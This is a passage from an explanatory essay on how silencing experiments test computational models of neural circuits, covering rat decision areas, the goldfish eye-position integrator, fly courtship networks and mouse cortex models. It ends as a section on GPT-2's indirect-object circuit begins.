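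Suppose that silencing one side of the brain adds a constant push of −0.2. The resting point for "go right" moves from 1 to about 0.88, and the tipping point moves from 0 to about 0.21. The distance between them shrinks from 1 to 0.67, so noise is more likely to switch x to "go left". The distance from the "go left" resting point to the tipping point grows to about 1.3. Once x has settled, the chance of a switch is the same whether the original evidence was strong or weak, so the bias doesn't depend on the stimulus. If the network were still holding a graded total, the push would reverse close decisions far more often than easy ones.

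Piet and colleagues fitted all three configurations to the FOF results, and only the memory configuration could account for the bias. It also accounted for the effects of silencing with light in the same task. In a different task, it correctly predicted that silencing the FOF would cause a deficit that depends on how long the rat has to remember its choice. This prediction is the best evidence for the model, because Piet and colleagues built it to explain the click task and it could easily have failed in another.

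### Other models of the same area

Fitting can only compare models that somebody has written down, as with the exclusive-or circuits. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* offers another explanation for errors that persist on easy trials, which is that rats sometimes try the less promising option on purpose. When researchers silenced the secondary motor cortex on one side, the rats made more of these errors on visual, auditory and combined trials. A single parameter that reduced the value of all actions towards the opposite side explained the effects on all three types of trial.

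The standard rat atlas counts the FOF as part of the secondary motor cortex, so the two accounts may concern largely the same tissue. In one, the rat loses a choice it has already made, while in the other, it places less value on going in that direction. Both accounts place the effect after the processing of individual clicks, and their agreement gives some reason to trust that part of the conclusion. But they describe different operations, and Piet and colleagues did not include a change in value among their three configurations.

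The role that a model fit assigns to the FOF also depends on the task. In *The rat frontal orienting field dynamically encodes value for economic decisions*, Bao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) silenced the FOF while rats chose between a lottery and a small guaranteed reward, and the rats chose the lottery less often. In a model of economic choice, this was best explained by a change in the curvature of the rats' utility function, which describes how much they value larger rewards compared with smaller ones. That model has no running total of clicks, and the accumulator model has no utility function, so neither fit alone could reveal a single job that affects both tasks. The FOF may do such a job, such as holding or comparing the values of two actions.

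Recordings make it harder to maintain that the FOF has only a late role. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* (Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues, 2022) used a task in which the evidence can change direction partway through, so the rat may change its mind. The FOF encoded evidence the whole time the decision was forming, although the signal grew stronger until the time when the rat might have to act. So the FOF follows the decision from early on, even if its activity affects the choice mainly near the end. Monkey LIP showed the same gap between encoding and influence.

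### Where the accumulation happens

Erlich and colleagues concluded that neither of their two areas was likely to play a major part in accumulation, which leaves open where the brain accumulates evidence. The dorsal striatum is one candidate, because *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that rats need its front part to perform the click task normally. Accumulation may also happen in more than one place. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* describes silencing seven cortical areas in mice that were comparing the number of towers on their left and right. Silencing different areas weakened the influence of evidence over different stretches of time. If many areas each hold part of the total for a different length of time, no single silencing experiment will show where accumulation happens.

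Recording from one area while silencing another can help show where in the sequence an operation occurs. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, researchers silenced the superior colliculus, which helps to control eye movements, in monkeys and recorded from LIP in half of the sessions. LIP activity built up for longer and climbed higher before the monkey committed to a choice, reaching about 26 spikes a second instead of 21. The early build-up was also slightly slower, but the main change was in the level at which it stopped. The researchers concluded that silencing had impaired a threshold downstream of LIP, which corresponds to the bound B in the accumulator model. They could infer this from LIP activity, which rose past the level at which a decision normally ends, as well as from the monkeys' choices.

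## The eye-position integrator: silencing as a test between models

Silencing has given a clearer answer about a much smaller accumulator, the oculomotor integrator in the brainstem, which holds the eyes still between movements. To move the eyes, other neurons send the integrator a brief burst of activity that specifies a velocity. After the burst ends, the muscles have to keep pulling steadily to hold the eyes in their new position. The integrator adds up the bursts and stores the total as a firing rate that persists until the next movement.

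The goldfish integrator has only about 100 neurons, spread over both sides of the brainstem. Neurons on each side fire faster the further the eyes point toward that side. Each neuron has its own threshold eye position, beyond which its firing rate rises almost linearly. A researcher recording from an active neuron can therefore read off the stored eye position and compare it with the actual one.

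### How feedback can hold a firing rate

A single neuron doesn't seem able to store the total by itself. When researchers slowly raise and lower a current injected into one of these cells, its firing rate follows the current and shows almost no memory of earlier values. The traditional explanation is that the neurons keep one another firing. In the simplest model, the firing rate r changes as follows:

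τ dr/dt = −r + wr + input

Here τ is the time constant with which activity fades in a neuron without feedback, and w is the strength of the feedback. When there is no input, the right-hand side is −(1 − w)r, so the rate decays with an effective time constant of τ/(1 − w). (This is the memory term of the rats' accumulator model, with λ = −(1 − w)/τ.)

If τ is 0.1 seconds, the memory depends on w like this:

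| Feedback w | Effective time constant | Firing rate left after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 s | Almost none |
| 0.495 | 0.2 s | 0.6% |
| 0.98 | 5 s | 82% |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 90% |
| 1 | Infinite | 100% |

The feedback has to be very precise, since lowering w from 0.99 to 0.98 halves the time constant. If w is above 1, the rate grows without any input. Goldfish apparently use vision to keep the feedback tuned. *Plasticity and tuning of the time course of analog persistent firing* (Major, Baker and colleagues, 2004) found that prolonged visual training could cut the time constant of some cells more than tenfold, to under a second. In the equation, lowering w from 0.99 to 0.9 would produce a tenfold cut. Normal vision then gradually moved the cells back towards stability.

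The anatomy suggests two sources of positive feedback. Excitatory neurons project to their own side of the brainstem, so they can directly sustain firing in their neighbours. Inhibitory neurons project to the other side, so the two sides can inhibit each other. If the right side fires faster, it suppresses the left side, which then inhibits the right side less and lets it fire faster still.

We can write this down with one equation for each side, where R and L are the firing rates on the right and left:

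τ dR/dt = −R + aR − bL + T

τ dL/dt = −L + aL − bR + T

The strength of excitation within a side is a, the strength of inhibition between the sides is b, and T is a steady background input. Subtracting one equation from the other gives an equation for the difference D = R − L, which represents eye position:

τ dD/dt = −D + (a + b)D

The total feedback w is a + b. If each source supplies half of it, a and b are both 0.495, and the circuit holds eye position with a time constant of about 10 seconds. If an experimenter silences the left side, the right side has only its own excitation, and its time constant falls to 0.1/(1 − 0.495), or about 0.2 seconds.

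### Silencing one side

Aksay, Olasagasti and colleagues (2007), in *Functional dissection of circuitry in a neural integrator*, tested whether mutual inhibition supplies feedback in this way. They silenced the left side of the goldfish integrator with drugs while recording eye position and the firing of neurons on the right. In other experiments, they silenced part of the right side and recorded from the spared neurons on that side.

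In the mutual-inhibition model, suppose that T is 30 spikes per second, so both sides fire at 30 when the eyes point straight ahead. R might be 10 and L 50 when the eyes point left, and the reverse when they point right. With the left side silenced, the model predicts that R climbs towards 30/(1 − 0.495), or about 59, from either starting point, and covers most of the distance within half a second. The climb is smaller from 50 than from 10, but the memory fails in both cases.

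If each side could hold its own firing rate without help from the other, silencing the left side would cause no drift. The results in fish matched neither prediction.

| | Right-side neuron firing slowly | Right-side neuron firing fast |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual inhibition supplies much of the feedback | Drifts | Drifts |
| Each side needs nothing from the other | Holds steady | Holds steady |
| Result with the left side silenced | Drifts upwards | Holds steady |

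The drift covered only half of the range of eye positions. Silencing part of the same side had the opposite effect. Removing inhibition leaves high rates stable and makes low rates drift, while removing excitation does the reverse, according to the summary in *Bridging single-neuron measurements and network function*, a talk by Goldman, a member of the team.

Aksay and colleagues rejected the idea that mutual inhibition provides the positive feedback for integration. They built new models in which a neuron has little effect on its targets until its firing rate passes a threshold. If this threshold is about 30 spikes per second in the example above, the left side sends almost no inhibition when it fires at 10 and the right side fires at 50, so silencing the left side then makes no difference. When the right side fires at 10, the left side fires at 50 and inhibits it, so silencing the left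 side raises the right side's rate.

The same threshold breaks the feedback loop. Mutual inhibition can amplify a change only if both sides inhibit each other at the same time, and in these models the slower side always fires too slowly to inhibit the faster one. The faster side sustains its own activity by excitation and holds the slower side at the right low rate. Aksay and colleagues concluded that each side generates its own persistent activity and that inhibition coordinates the two.

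The evidence against the old model is stronger than the evidence for the new one, because the researchers devised the new one after seeing the results. Some independent support comes from another goldfish experiment, in which researchers cut the connections between the two sides. Persistent firing and its time constant survived, although the range of eye movement shrank and the eyes shifted towards the nose.

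### Why the experiment could reject a model

Aksay and colleagues' experiment was useful because the competing accounts of the integrator predicted different firing in the neurons that were still working. If they had checked only whether the fish could hold its gaze, they would have found that the integrator is necessary, which would not have helped because everyone agreed that it holds the gaze and disagreed about how.

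Those predictions depended on knowing what the circuit stores. Researchers could measure eye position directly and already knew how each neuron's firing rate varied with it. In the click task, by contrast, the running total is internal to the rat, so Erlich and colleagues had to infer it from the rat's choices.

Recording the remaining neurons also avoided confusion between storing the eye position and using it. Both sides of the integrator help control the eyes, so silencing one could move them even if the other side's memory was intact. Fisher, Olasagasti and colleagues (2013), in *A Modeling Framework for Deriving the Structural and Functional Architecture*, therefore plotted the drift in each neuron's firing against its firing rate, not against eye position.

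The timing helped too, because the researchers recorded immediately after injecting the drug, when the circuit had had little chance to retune itself.

Writing the competing ideas as precise equations helped the experiment distinguish between them. In both the old model and the new one, the two sides inhibit each other. Someone who knew only that would probably expect silencing one side to have some effect, and it did. The result counted against the old model because that model also predicted drift at high firing rates, where there was none.

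### Fitting a hundred neurons at once

Fisher and colleagues then looked for all the wirings that could account for what researchers knew about the goldfish circuit. Their model had 100 neurons, with 25 excitatory and 25 inhibitory on each side. They took the relationship between eye position and firing rate directly from recordings for 37 of the neurons, and slightly varied those recordings to create the other 63.

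They first built a model neuron that matched a real cell's response to injected current almost spike for spike. They used it to work out how much current each neuron would need to keep firing at its recorded rate at every eye position. They then searched for connection strengths that would make each neuron's excitatory, inhibitory and background inputs add up to that current.

Each neuron can receive input from the 25 excitatory neurons on its own side (including itself), the 25 inhibitory neurons on the other side and a background source. That makes 51 unknown input strengths per neuron and 5,100 in all. Many combinations would give the right total current, so recordings from an undisturbed fish could not determine the wiring.

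The silencing results narrowed the choice of models. If a neuron's firing stayed steady after the researchers silenced the other side, it could not have been receiving much inhibition from that side at that firing rate. Fisher and colleagues added this condition for firing rates that correspond to eye positions more than about 5 degrees into the neuron's own half of the range.

Fisher and colleagues were more cautious about the experiments that silenced part of the same side. A spared neuron's low firing rate might stay stable, even if the neuron had lost some excitation, because neurons on the intact side were still driving it steadily. They therefore applied this condition in only some of their fits, to get a lower bound on how many circuits worked, rather than using it to rule circuits out altogether.

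The silencing results fitted badly with connections whose effect levels off quickly as the sending neuron fires faster. Such a connection already passes much of its maximum current at low rates, so silencing even a slowly firing neuron would disturb its targets. Aksay and colleagues found no such disturbance. An earlier model of the integrator, published before the silencing experiments were done, relied entirely on connections of this kind.

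To match the speed of the drift, the model also needed a process in the excitatory connections that lasts about a second, much longer than the 0.1 seconds in the example above. In the simple equation, if τ is 1 second, a w of only 0.9 gives a memory of 10 seconds. A slow process inside the cells or their connections would therefore reduce the precision the network needs. Fisher and colleagues suggested a few biological candidates but did not identify which one the fish uses.

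All the well-fitting circuits also used inhibition as Aksay and colleagues had proposed. When the eyes pointed left, the left side strongly inhibited the right and received almost nothing back, and the reverse happened when they pointed right. Because inhibition is strong in only one direction at a time, the two sides never operate as a feedback loop, although an anatomical map would suggest one by showing inhibitory connections in both directions.

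The fitted circuits reproduced the drifts in simulations. This shows that a single circuit can satisfy all the data together, which is not guaranteed when the data come from such different experiments. The match is not a successful prediction, though, because Fisher and colleagues had used the silencing results to choose the connection strengths.

### Wirings that the data could not separate

The model needs a threshold, which two different kinds of circuit can provide. In one, the threshold is in the connections, which pass little current until the sending neuron fires fast. In the other, the connections pass current roughly in proportion to firing, but the important inhibitory inputs come only from neurons with high thresholds, which start firing when the eyes have moved well towards the neurons' side.

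Silencing a whole side cannot distinguish these circuits, because in both, a side firing slowly sends almost no inhibition. Exclusive-or circuits A and D posed the same problem. But Fisher and colleagues had working simulations of both integrator circuits, so they could look for a more selective experiment to tell them apart. They removed 12 of the 25 inhibitory neurons on the right side of each simulation.

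| Neurons removed | Threshold in the connections | Inhibition from high-threshold neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 with the lowest thresholds | Strong drift | Little effect |
| The 12 with the highest thresholds | Little effect | Strong drift |

They proposed doing this in larval zebrafish, which are transparent, so researchers can silence chosen neurons with light. In a real circuit, the result might not clearly favour either mechanism, since mixtures of the two also fitted the goldfish data.

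Fisher and colleagues measured which other changes in wiring the circuit could tolerate. It failed if they shifted all the inputs to a neuron in the same direction, or upset the balance between excitation and inhibition or between high-threshold and low-threshold neurons. But many changes that cancelled one another out had almost no effect. For example, some circuits used excitation from low-threshold neurons and others did without it.

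How serious this uncertainty is depends on what we want to explain. All these circuits add up velocity commands and store the total as a firing rate, with excitation sustaining the faster-firing side and inhibition controlling the slower one. They differ in which cells and connections do this. In Marr's terms, we learn more from the silencing results about the algorithm than about its implementation, whereas the reverse is usually true of silencing.

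A different theory could still explain the same drifts. For example, *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* makes a first comparison between a theory of how the remaining neurons compensate and data from the oculomotor integrator, but leaves a strict test for future work.

### Later work in zebrafish

Experiments on larval zebrafish suggest that the simple feedback equation leaves out some of what the integrator does. The equation gives the whole population one time constant. Miri, Daie and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial gradients and multidimensional dynamics in a neural integrator circuit*, used optical recording to show that how long a cell's firing persists varies with its position in the circuit. Fisher and colleagues could accommodate this kind of spatial layout by strengthening connections between nearby neurons, and their model still fitted the goldfish data.

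In *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator*, Gonçalves, Arrenberg and colleagues (2014) started from the problem that many feedback models can explain the usual observations with different mixtures of excitation and inhibition. They used light to disturb the zebrafish integrator briefly and watched where the eyes settled afterwards. Inhibiting one side moved the eyes towards the centre when they were pointing to that side, while exciting one side moved them towards the centre only when they were pointing to the other side. Both changes lasted after the light went off.

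In the two-sided equations, a brief disturbance changes D by the same amount wherever the eyes are pointing, so it should push them outwards as readily as inwards. Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that the real circuit is organised around the eyes' central resting position, and that this organisation stabilises it against random disturbances. Their experiment doesn't overturn Aksay and colleagues' rejection of the mutual-inhibition model, but a successful replacement has to explain how the circuit responds to a brief disturbance as well as to the loss of one side.

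## Fly courtship and mouse touch: models trained or tested on silencing

The integrator models were small enough for researchers to say what each variable stood for. Other researchers fit much larger networks, with many thousands of adjustable connections, to an animal's behaviour or neural activity. Many different networks can fit such data equally well, and silencing can help choose between them. Researchers can include the silencing results in the training data, or withhold them and check whether the trained network predicts them.

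### Silencing 23 types of visual neuron

A courting male fruit fly chases the female and sings to her by vibrating a wing, guided mainly by sight. Visual projection neurons carry visual signals from his optic lobes to his central brain. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues studied the main group of these neurons, which has 57 known types, in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024). Earlier work suggested that each type detects one visual feature and drives one behaviour. For example, LPLC2 neurons respond to looming objects and trigger an escape take-off, while LC10a neurons help the male follow the female.

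Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types, each in a separate group of males, by genetically blocking the signals the neurons send. In two groups, the genetic tool silenced a pair of types together. They recorded the movements and songs of 459 courting pairs for up to half an hour each. The male had a silenced type in 384 pairs and was a control in the other 75.

Males without working LC10a neurons often failed to start chasing. Silencing LC6 or LC26 instead made males chase more persistently. Silencing any of five other groups of neurons changed the balance between the fly's two main kinds of song, as did silencing LC6.

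Silencing any single neuron type affected courtship much less than blindness did. Silencing LC10a increased the average distance between male and female by about 1 mm, whereas blindness increased it by nearly 5 mm. The genetic silencing probably lasted much longer than the recordings, so the flies' brains may have had time to compensate.

### Knockout training

Cowley and colleagues then built a network that predicts a male's behaviour from what he sees. It has three stages:

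- The **vision stage** takes ten reconstructed images of the female as the male saw her over the last 300 milliseconds, and reduces each image to 16 numbers.
- The **bottleneck** combines these numbers into the values of 23 units, one for each silenced type. Each unit represents the total activity of all the neurons of its type.
- The **decision stage** uses three layers of 128 units to turn those 23 values into six predictions, which are the male's forward, sideways and turning speeds and the probabilities of three kinds of song.

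All the information the network uses about the female must pass through the bottleneck. Each unit there starts with an arbitrary cell-type label, and knockout training makes that label meaningful. When a training example comes from a male with a silenced cell type, the researchers set the matching unit to zero and train the rest of the network to predict what that male did. They leave all the units on for control males.

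A simplified example shows how this can work without any recordings from neurons. Suppose that a male's speed is S + P, where S depends on the female's size and P on her position, and that one cell type carries S and another carries P. Silencing the first type leaves a speed of P, and silencing the second leaves S. Here are three networks with two units each, whose values add up to the predicted speed:

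| Unit 1 carries | Unit 2 carries | Prediction with both on | Unit 1 at zero | Unit 2 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | P | S + P | P | S |
| P | S | S + P | S | P |
| Half of S + P | Half of S + P | S + P | Half of S + P | Half of S + P |

All three predict the behavior of normal males perfectly, but only the first also predicts the behavior of both groups of males with silenced neurons. Training on all the data therefore pushes each unit to carry the same signal as its cell type. In Cowley and colleagues' simulations, where the true activity was known, the method recovered the activity of the silenced units, provided that silencing them had changed the output.

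The comparison networks had the same structure and were trained on the same fly data, either with a random unit set to zero or with every unit left on. Knockout training better predicted how average behaviour differed between the groups of silenced males, but it helped less with moment-to-moment behaviour. In five of ten training runs from different random starting points, it predicted forward speed significantly better than the version with every unit on.

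### Predicting the neurons' responses

Cowley and colleagues also ran a harder test, comparing the network with neural recordings that had not been used to train it. They held male flies in place on a floating ball, showed them a moving artificial female, and recorded activity in five of the silenced neuron types. They then compared each type's response with the value of its matching unit when the network received the same images.

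The score for each match was a noise-corrected R², which is 1 if the unit accounts for all the variation in the neurons' average response apart from noise, and 0 if it accounts for none. The average was about 0.35, significantly higher than for the comparison networks.

That is impressive for a network trained only on behaviour, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The score is also lenient in some ways. It ignores the size and sign of the response, so a unit whose activity falls whenever the neurons become more active can still count as a good match. The researchers also used the recordings to fit a smoothing filter and threshold for each comparison. And the 0.35 comes from the run that best predicted both behaviour and neural responses, so a typical run would probably do worse. On the other hand, a male held in place watching a screen may not be in the same state as a courting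 male, which would lower the score even for a good model.

When Cowley and colleagues used the recordings to fit a weighted mixture of all 23 units to each cell type, the score rose to about 0.65, and the comparison networks did about as well. So training on courtship was enough to get the right sort of visual information into the bottleneck. Knockout training seems to have helped mainly by putting more of that information in the right units, which we need to learn what a particular cell type does.

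### Silencing combinations in the model

Testing every combination of 23 cell types would take more than eight million experiments, not counting repeats. In the network, Cowley and colleagues could ablate any combination. They held each ablated unit at its average value because zero could be far from its normal range, which alone could disrupt the later stages.

The researchers first ablated the unit that made the least difference to the network's predictions. They kept it ablated while they removed the next least important unit, and so on. Ablating any one unit made little or no difference, but performance eventually had to fall as they ablated more. Most units contributed to several behaviours, and several units contributed to each behaviour.

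In one test, only the size of the artificial female changed. Ablating ten of the units had no effect on the predicted forward speed, but ablating only the other 13 changed it greatly. As a group, the 13 were therefore both necessary and sufficient for that output. For one kind of song, the network needed all but two of the units.

Ablating either LC12 or the LC10bc pair made predictions of one kind of song worse, but ablating both improved them, because their effects had partly cancelled each other out. Similarly, in the Space Invaders network, ablating one part did harm that ablating a second part reversed.

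Cowley and colleagues conclude that male courtship depends on many types of visual neurons acting together, including types that researchers had associated with escape. In a map of the fly's neural connections, they found that about 60% of the cell types that send signals to these visual neurons connect to at least two of the types they studied, and about 56% of the cell types that receive signals from these neurons receive them from at least two. That fits a shared code, although two types can converge on the same target without both being used in courtship.

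The map came from a female, so it may lack connections that males use in courtship. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* maps the male's nervous system, including both optic lobes, so researchers can check for the same pattern there.

### What the fly model can't settle

Even without the network, the silencing results support the general claim that courtship uses more than one type of visual neuron. A separate study, *Visual recognition of the anteroposterior female body axis drives spatial elements*, also found that male courtship depends on several independent populations of these neurons.

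The evidence for particular combinations is weaker. The network was trained on males with one cell type silenced, or in two cases a pair, and nobody has checked its predictions for larger combinations in flies. This matters most where cell types can compensate for each other, because silencing them one at a time may then have no effect. Cowley and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer what a cell type responds to when silencing it doesn't noticeably change behaviour.

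The bottleneck also includes only about half of the known types. The omitted types were working normally in the flies, but in the network their signals have to pass through the 23 units, so a unit could appear to carry information that comes from an omitted type. Adding spare units did not improve the predictions. With many spare units, the trained network tends not to use the units that the researchers keep setting to zero.

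Another difficulty is that silencing changes what a male sees as well as how he responds to it. A male with LC9 silenced spends much less time near the female, so his view of her differs from a control male's. Cowley and colleagues suggest using virtual reality or robotic females to show both groups the same thing.

Finally, they designed the decision stage to predict well, not to resemble the fly's brain. The bottleneck units give a fairly specific hypothesis about what each cell type encodes and which behaviours it affects, but the three layers after them do not give a comparable one about how the brain combines these signals to choose a speed or a song.

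### Two circuits with the same normal activity

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, fitted networks only to undisturbed activity, then checked whether the networks predicted the effects of silencing. They call this a perturbation test.

Undisturbed activity may not be enough to tell two circuits apart. Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are both active on half of all trials and both quiet on the rest. A feedforward circuit produces this pattern if an outside input activates A on half of the trials and A always activates B. A recurrent circuit can produce the same pattern if each area has its own independent input, which arrives on about 29% of trials, and whichever area becomes active also activates the other. The chance that neither input arrives is about 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5, so both areas are again active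 on half of the trials.

| Circuit | Both areas active, undisturbed | A active with B silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 50% | 50% |
| Recurrent | 50% | 29% |

Silencing B distinguishes the two circuits because B contributes to A's activity only in the recurrent one. Observing when A and B are active could not distinguish them.

Sourmpis and colleagues built more realistic versions of both circuits, with 250 simulated neurons in each area. They tuned the circuits so that every neuron had nearly the same average activity in both, and so that a stimulus activated both areas on about half of the trials. They called these trials hits. They then fitted new networks to recordings of 1,000 trials from each circuit, with each neuron in a fitted network corresponding to one neuron in the original.

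One kind of fitted network was generic. Any neuron could connect to any other, and its connections could be excitatory, inhibitory or a mixture. The other kind had biological constraints:

- Each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, a rule known as Dale's law.
- Inhibitory neurons connect only to neurons in their own area.
- Neurons send brief spikes instead of a continuously varying signal.
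- The fitting procedure favours sparse connections between areas.

Neither kind had any information about whether the original circuit was feedforward or recurrent.

### The better fit made worse predictions

The generic networks matched new undisturbed trials slightly better than the constrained networks did. But when Sourmpis and colleagues simulated the effects of light on area B, the generic networks mispredicted the change in hit rate by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the constrained networks. These averages include both trials in which the light activated B and trials in which it silenced B.

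Silencing B in the generic networks made every trial a hit. In the original circuits, silencing B didn't change the hit rate if the circuit was feedforward and lowered it by only 3 points if it was recurrent.

To find out which constraints helped, they removed one at a time and refitted the networks. The table shows how much activity in area A differed from that in the original circuit, so lower numbers are better.

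| Fitted network | Feedforward, undisturbed | Feedforward, light on B | Recurrent, undisturbed | Recurrent, light on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| All constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Without sparse connections | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

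Judged by the undisturbed columns alone, the generic network is the best. Dale's law and local inhibition made the clearest difference to the predictions for light. Removing spikes had no significant effect overall. The poor score in the last row, 1.37, varied too much between runs to be good evidence that sparse connections matter.

### Why two constraints mattered

This happens because the light silences an area by exciting its inhibitory neurons, which then suppress their neighbours. In undisturbed trials, excitatory and inhibitory neurons tend to become active together, so a fitted network can give them the wrong connections without making noticeable errors. The light stops them from being active together, and the wrong connections then lead to wrong predictions.

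Suppose that B's excitatory and inhibitory neurons both normally fire at a rate of 5, and that in the original circuit B sends nothing to A. With the light on, the excitatory neurons fall silent and the inhibitory ones fire at 20. A fitted network could have any of these connections from B to A:

| Strength from excitatory neurons | Strength from inhibitory neurons | Normal input to A | Input to A with the light on |
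|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −20 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +20 |

All three networks fit the undisturbed data perfectly. But in the second, silencing B also suppresses A, and in the third it strongly excites A, which might turn every trial into a hit. Dale's law rules out the third network, because its supposedly inhibitory neurons excite A. Requiring inhibition to be local rules out the second as well as the third, because B's inhibitory neurons then can't reach A.

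Dale's law also matters inside B, because if the neurons that receive the light could excite their neighbours, the light might activate the area instead of silencing it.

Sourmpis and colleagues explain their results similarly. The light acts on particular cell types, and these constraints ensure its direct effects have the right sign and reach the right area. They think spikes could matter more in experiments where precise timing is important. A perturbation test therefore checks the parts of a model that the perturbation depends on, and a model could pass while being wrong about other things.

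The constrained networks predicted the effects of light better than they identified the wiring. Their average error of 7 points was larger than the 3-point difference between the two original circuits when B was silenced, so the hit rate could not reliably distinguish the circuits. The researchers instead looked for an early rise in A's activity when they activated B, which should occur only if B connects back to A. Spikes and sparse connections seemed to help the networks get this right, but Sourmpis and colleagues describe these differences as subtle and probably less reproducible than the main result.

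### The test in mice

Sourmpis and colleagues also tested both kinds of network on an existing experiment in mice. On half of the trials, a device moved one whisker. After a one-second delay, a sound signaled that the mouse could lick a spout for water if it had felt the movement. The experimenters had recorded from the cortex in 18 mice. In separate sessions, they had silenced one cortical area at a time during the touch, the delay or the response.

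The fitted networks had 1,500 neurons, 250 from each of six areas between the first touch area and the motor area for the tongue and jaw. They also produced a simulated jaw movement, which a separate program classified as a lick or not.

The generic networks again fitted the undisturbed data better than the constrained networks but predicted the effects of silencing worse. Their predictions of the change in lick rate were off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for the constrained networks. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than in the artificial circuits. An error of 16 points is still large. If silencing an area cut licking from 70% to 50% of trials, a network with that error might predict a fall to only 66%.

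The constrained networks predicted the effects of silencing well for the first touch area and for two motor areas near the end of the chain, but they underestimated the effects for the other three areas. The mouse results may have been less clear because each network combined neurons from different sessions and animals, and left out the rest of the brain, including everything beneath the cortex.

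The prediction also wasn't completely blind, because Sourmpis and colleagues chose the strength of simulated light that made their model best match the mice's lick rates under silencing. They didn't use those results to adjust the model's connections, but tuning even one setting this way could make the final error look smaller.

The mouse test also covers only behaviour, because the experimenters did not record neural activity while they silenced an area. A network could predict the right number of licks even if its neurons responded to silencing quite differently from the mouse's. The goldfish experiments were more informative here because the researchers recorded from the neurons that were still working.

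### Training on silencing or saving it for the test

A reviewer of the mouse study suggested that adding silencing trials to the training data might improve the networks and make some of the constraints unnecessary. Sourmpis and colleagues agreed that this would probably improve predictions, but they had too few silencing trials for each area to train and test on them reliably. Training on them would also have undermined the test of whether constraints help a network predict the effects of a disturbance it was not trained on.

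Cowley and colleagues made the opposite choice and trained their network on far more silencing data, which let them match units to cell types without recording from the neurons. The drawback is that they tested its predictions for silenced males on new moments from the same groups of males. Those tests show that the network captured the effects of silencing LC10a, but not that it could have predicted them without being trained on them. The neural recordings independently tested the network's predictions of what the neurons respond to, but not of what happens when they are silenced.

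With enough data, researchers could train the fly network on most of the silenced types, or on all of them singly, and keep some combinations for testing. The best combinations to test would be types that, in the network, seem unimportant alone but important together, since a success there would be hard to explain by the training data alone.

### An explanation or a second system to explain?

A network that predicts the effects of silencing might help to plan experiments, as Sourmpis and colleagues show. For each neuron, they calculated the gradient, which is how much the jaw movement would change with a small change in that neuron's input. They then disturbed 20 neurons at a time, chosen by their gradients. Disturbing those with the highest gradients increased the movement, and disturbing those with the lowest reduced it. They have tried this only in simulation, with a fitted network in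 place of the mouse. If it works in real mice, experimenters will be able to steer a movement without knowing how the cortex produces it. Krakauer and colleagues complain about this gap between control and understanding.

A network that predicts the effects of silencing may not use the same algorithm as the brain. The exclusive-or circuits A and D give the same outputs as each other whichever hidden units an experimenter silences. A fitted network that worked like A would therefore pass every such test on a brain that worked like D, although its OR unit would have a different role.

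The same can happen with fitted networks. *CORNN* (2023) describes a fast way to fit networks to neural activity. In one test, the fitted network followed different equations from the network that generated the data, and the researchers hid some of the original neurons from it. It still reproduced the observed neurons' activity after a new disturbance. The researchers say that the fitted network's connections should not be interpreted as synapses, because they account for the network's overall dynamics, not its physical wiring. The fitted network could still provide an explanation at Marr's algorithmic level if someone can describe its dynamics, as with the one-bit memory that has two resting points.

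A model can also predict well with an entirely wrong mechanism. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, worked with a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew exactly. They used a language model to write and improve hundreds of programs for predicting the activity of 36 units in the fish's visual and movement circuits. The best program was far more accurate than standard forecasting methods on the kinds of visual motion it was trained on, but much worse on a new kind.

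In that program, a layer that processes motion relied on connections among its own units, which the real circuit doesn't have, and mostly didn't use the inputs it should have. When the researchers pushed the units to an extreme state and let them recover, the program produced oscillations that didn't occur in the simulated fish. The program's code was precise, but the researchers could not match its 256 hidden variables to parts of the circuit.

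They then repeated the search with information about the circuit's organisation, including which connections exist but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program now recovered the right pattern of excitation and inhibition. Its error in the effective connections was more than 30 times smaller than before, and it did much better on the unfamiliar motion. This supports the finding by Sourmpis and colleagues that constraints on wiring can matter more than a slightly better fit. But this case is easier than a real brain because Lueckmann and colleagues could observe every unit without noise and knew that their wiring information was correct.

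Whether a fitted network explains a computation depends on how much of the network we can interpret and check. The fly network explains part of courtship, because we can derive testable claims from it about what each cell type encodes. But for the steps from those signals to a song, it mostly replaces one system we don't understand with another. The replacement is much easier to study, since researchers can read every value and ablate any combination of units, but the microprocessor example showed that complete access isn't enough to explain a system.

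Shrinking a fitted network can make it easier to understand, because researchers have far fewer operations to describe. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes later work in which Cowley and colleagues trained large networks to predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to images. They compressed the result to about a thousandth of its size, then studied how the small version works. Researchers still have to test whether the macaque's brain performs the same operations.

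## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

Researchers who study a language model can read and change every activation in it, so they don't need to fit a second network to it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used that access in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject, which appears twice. Other researchers have since tested this explanation more than any other of its kind, and it has held up only in part.

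### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. In every layer, the model's components read from the stream, compute something and add the result back. There are two kinds of component:
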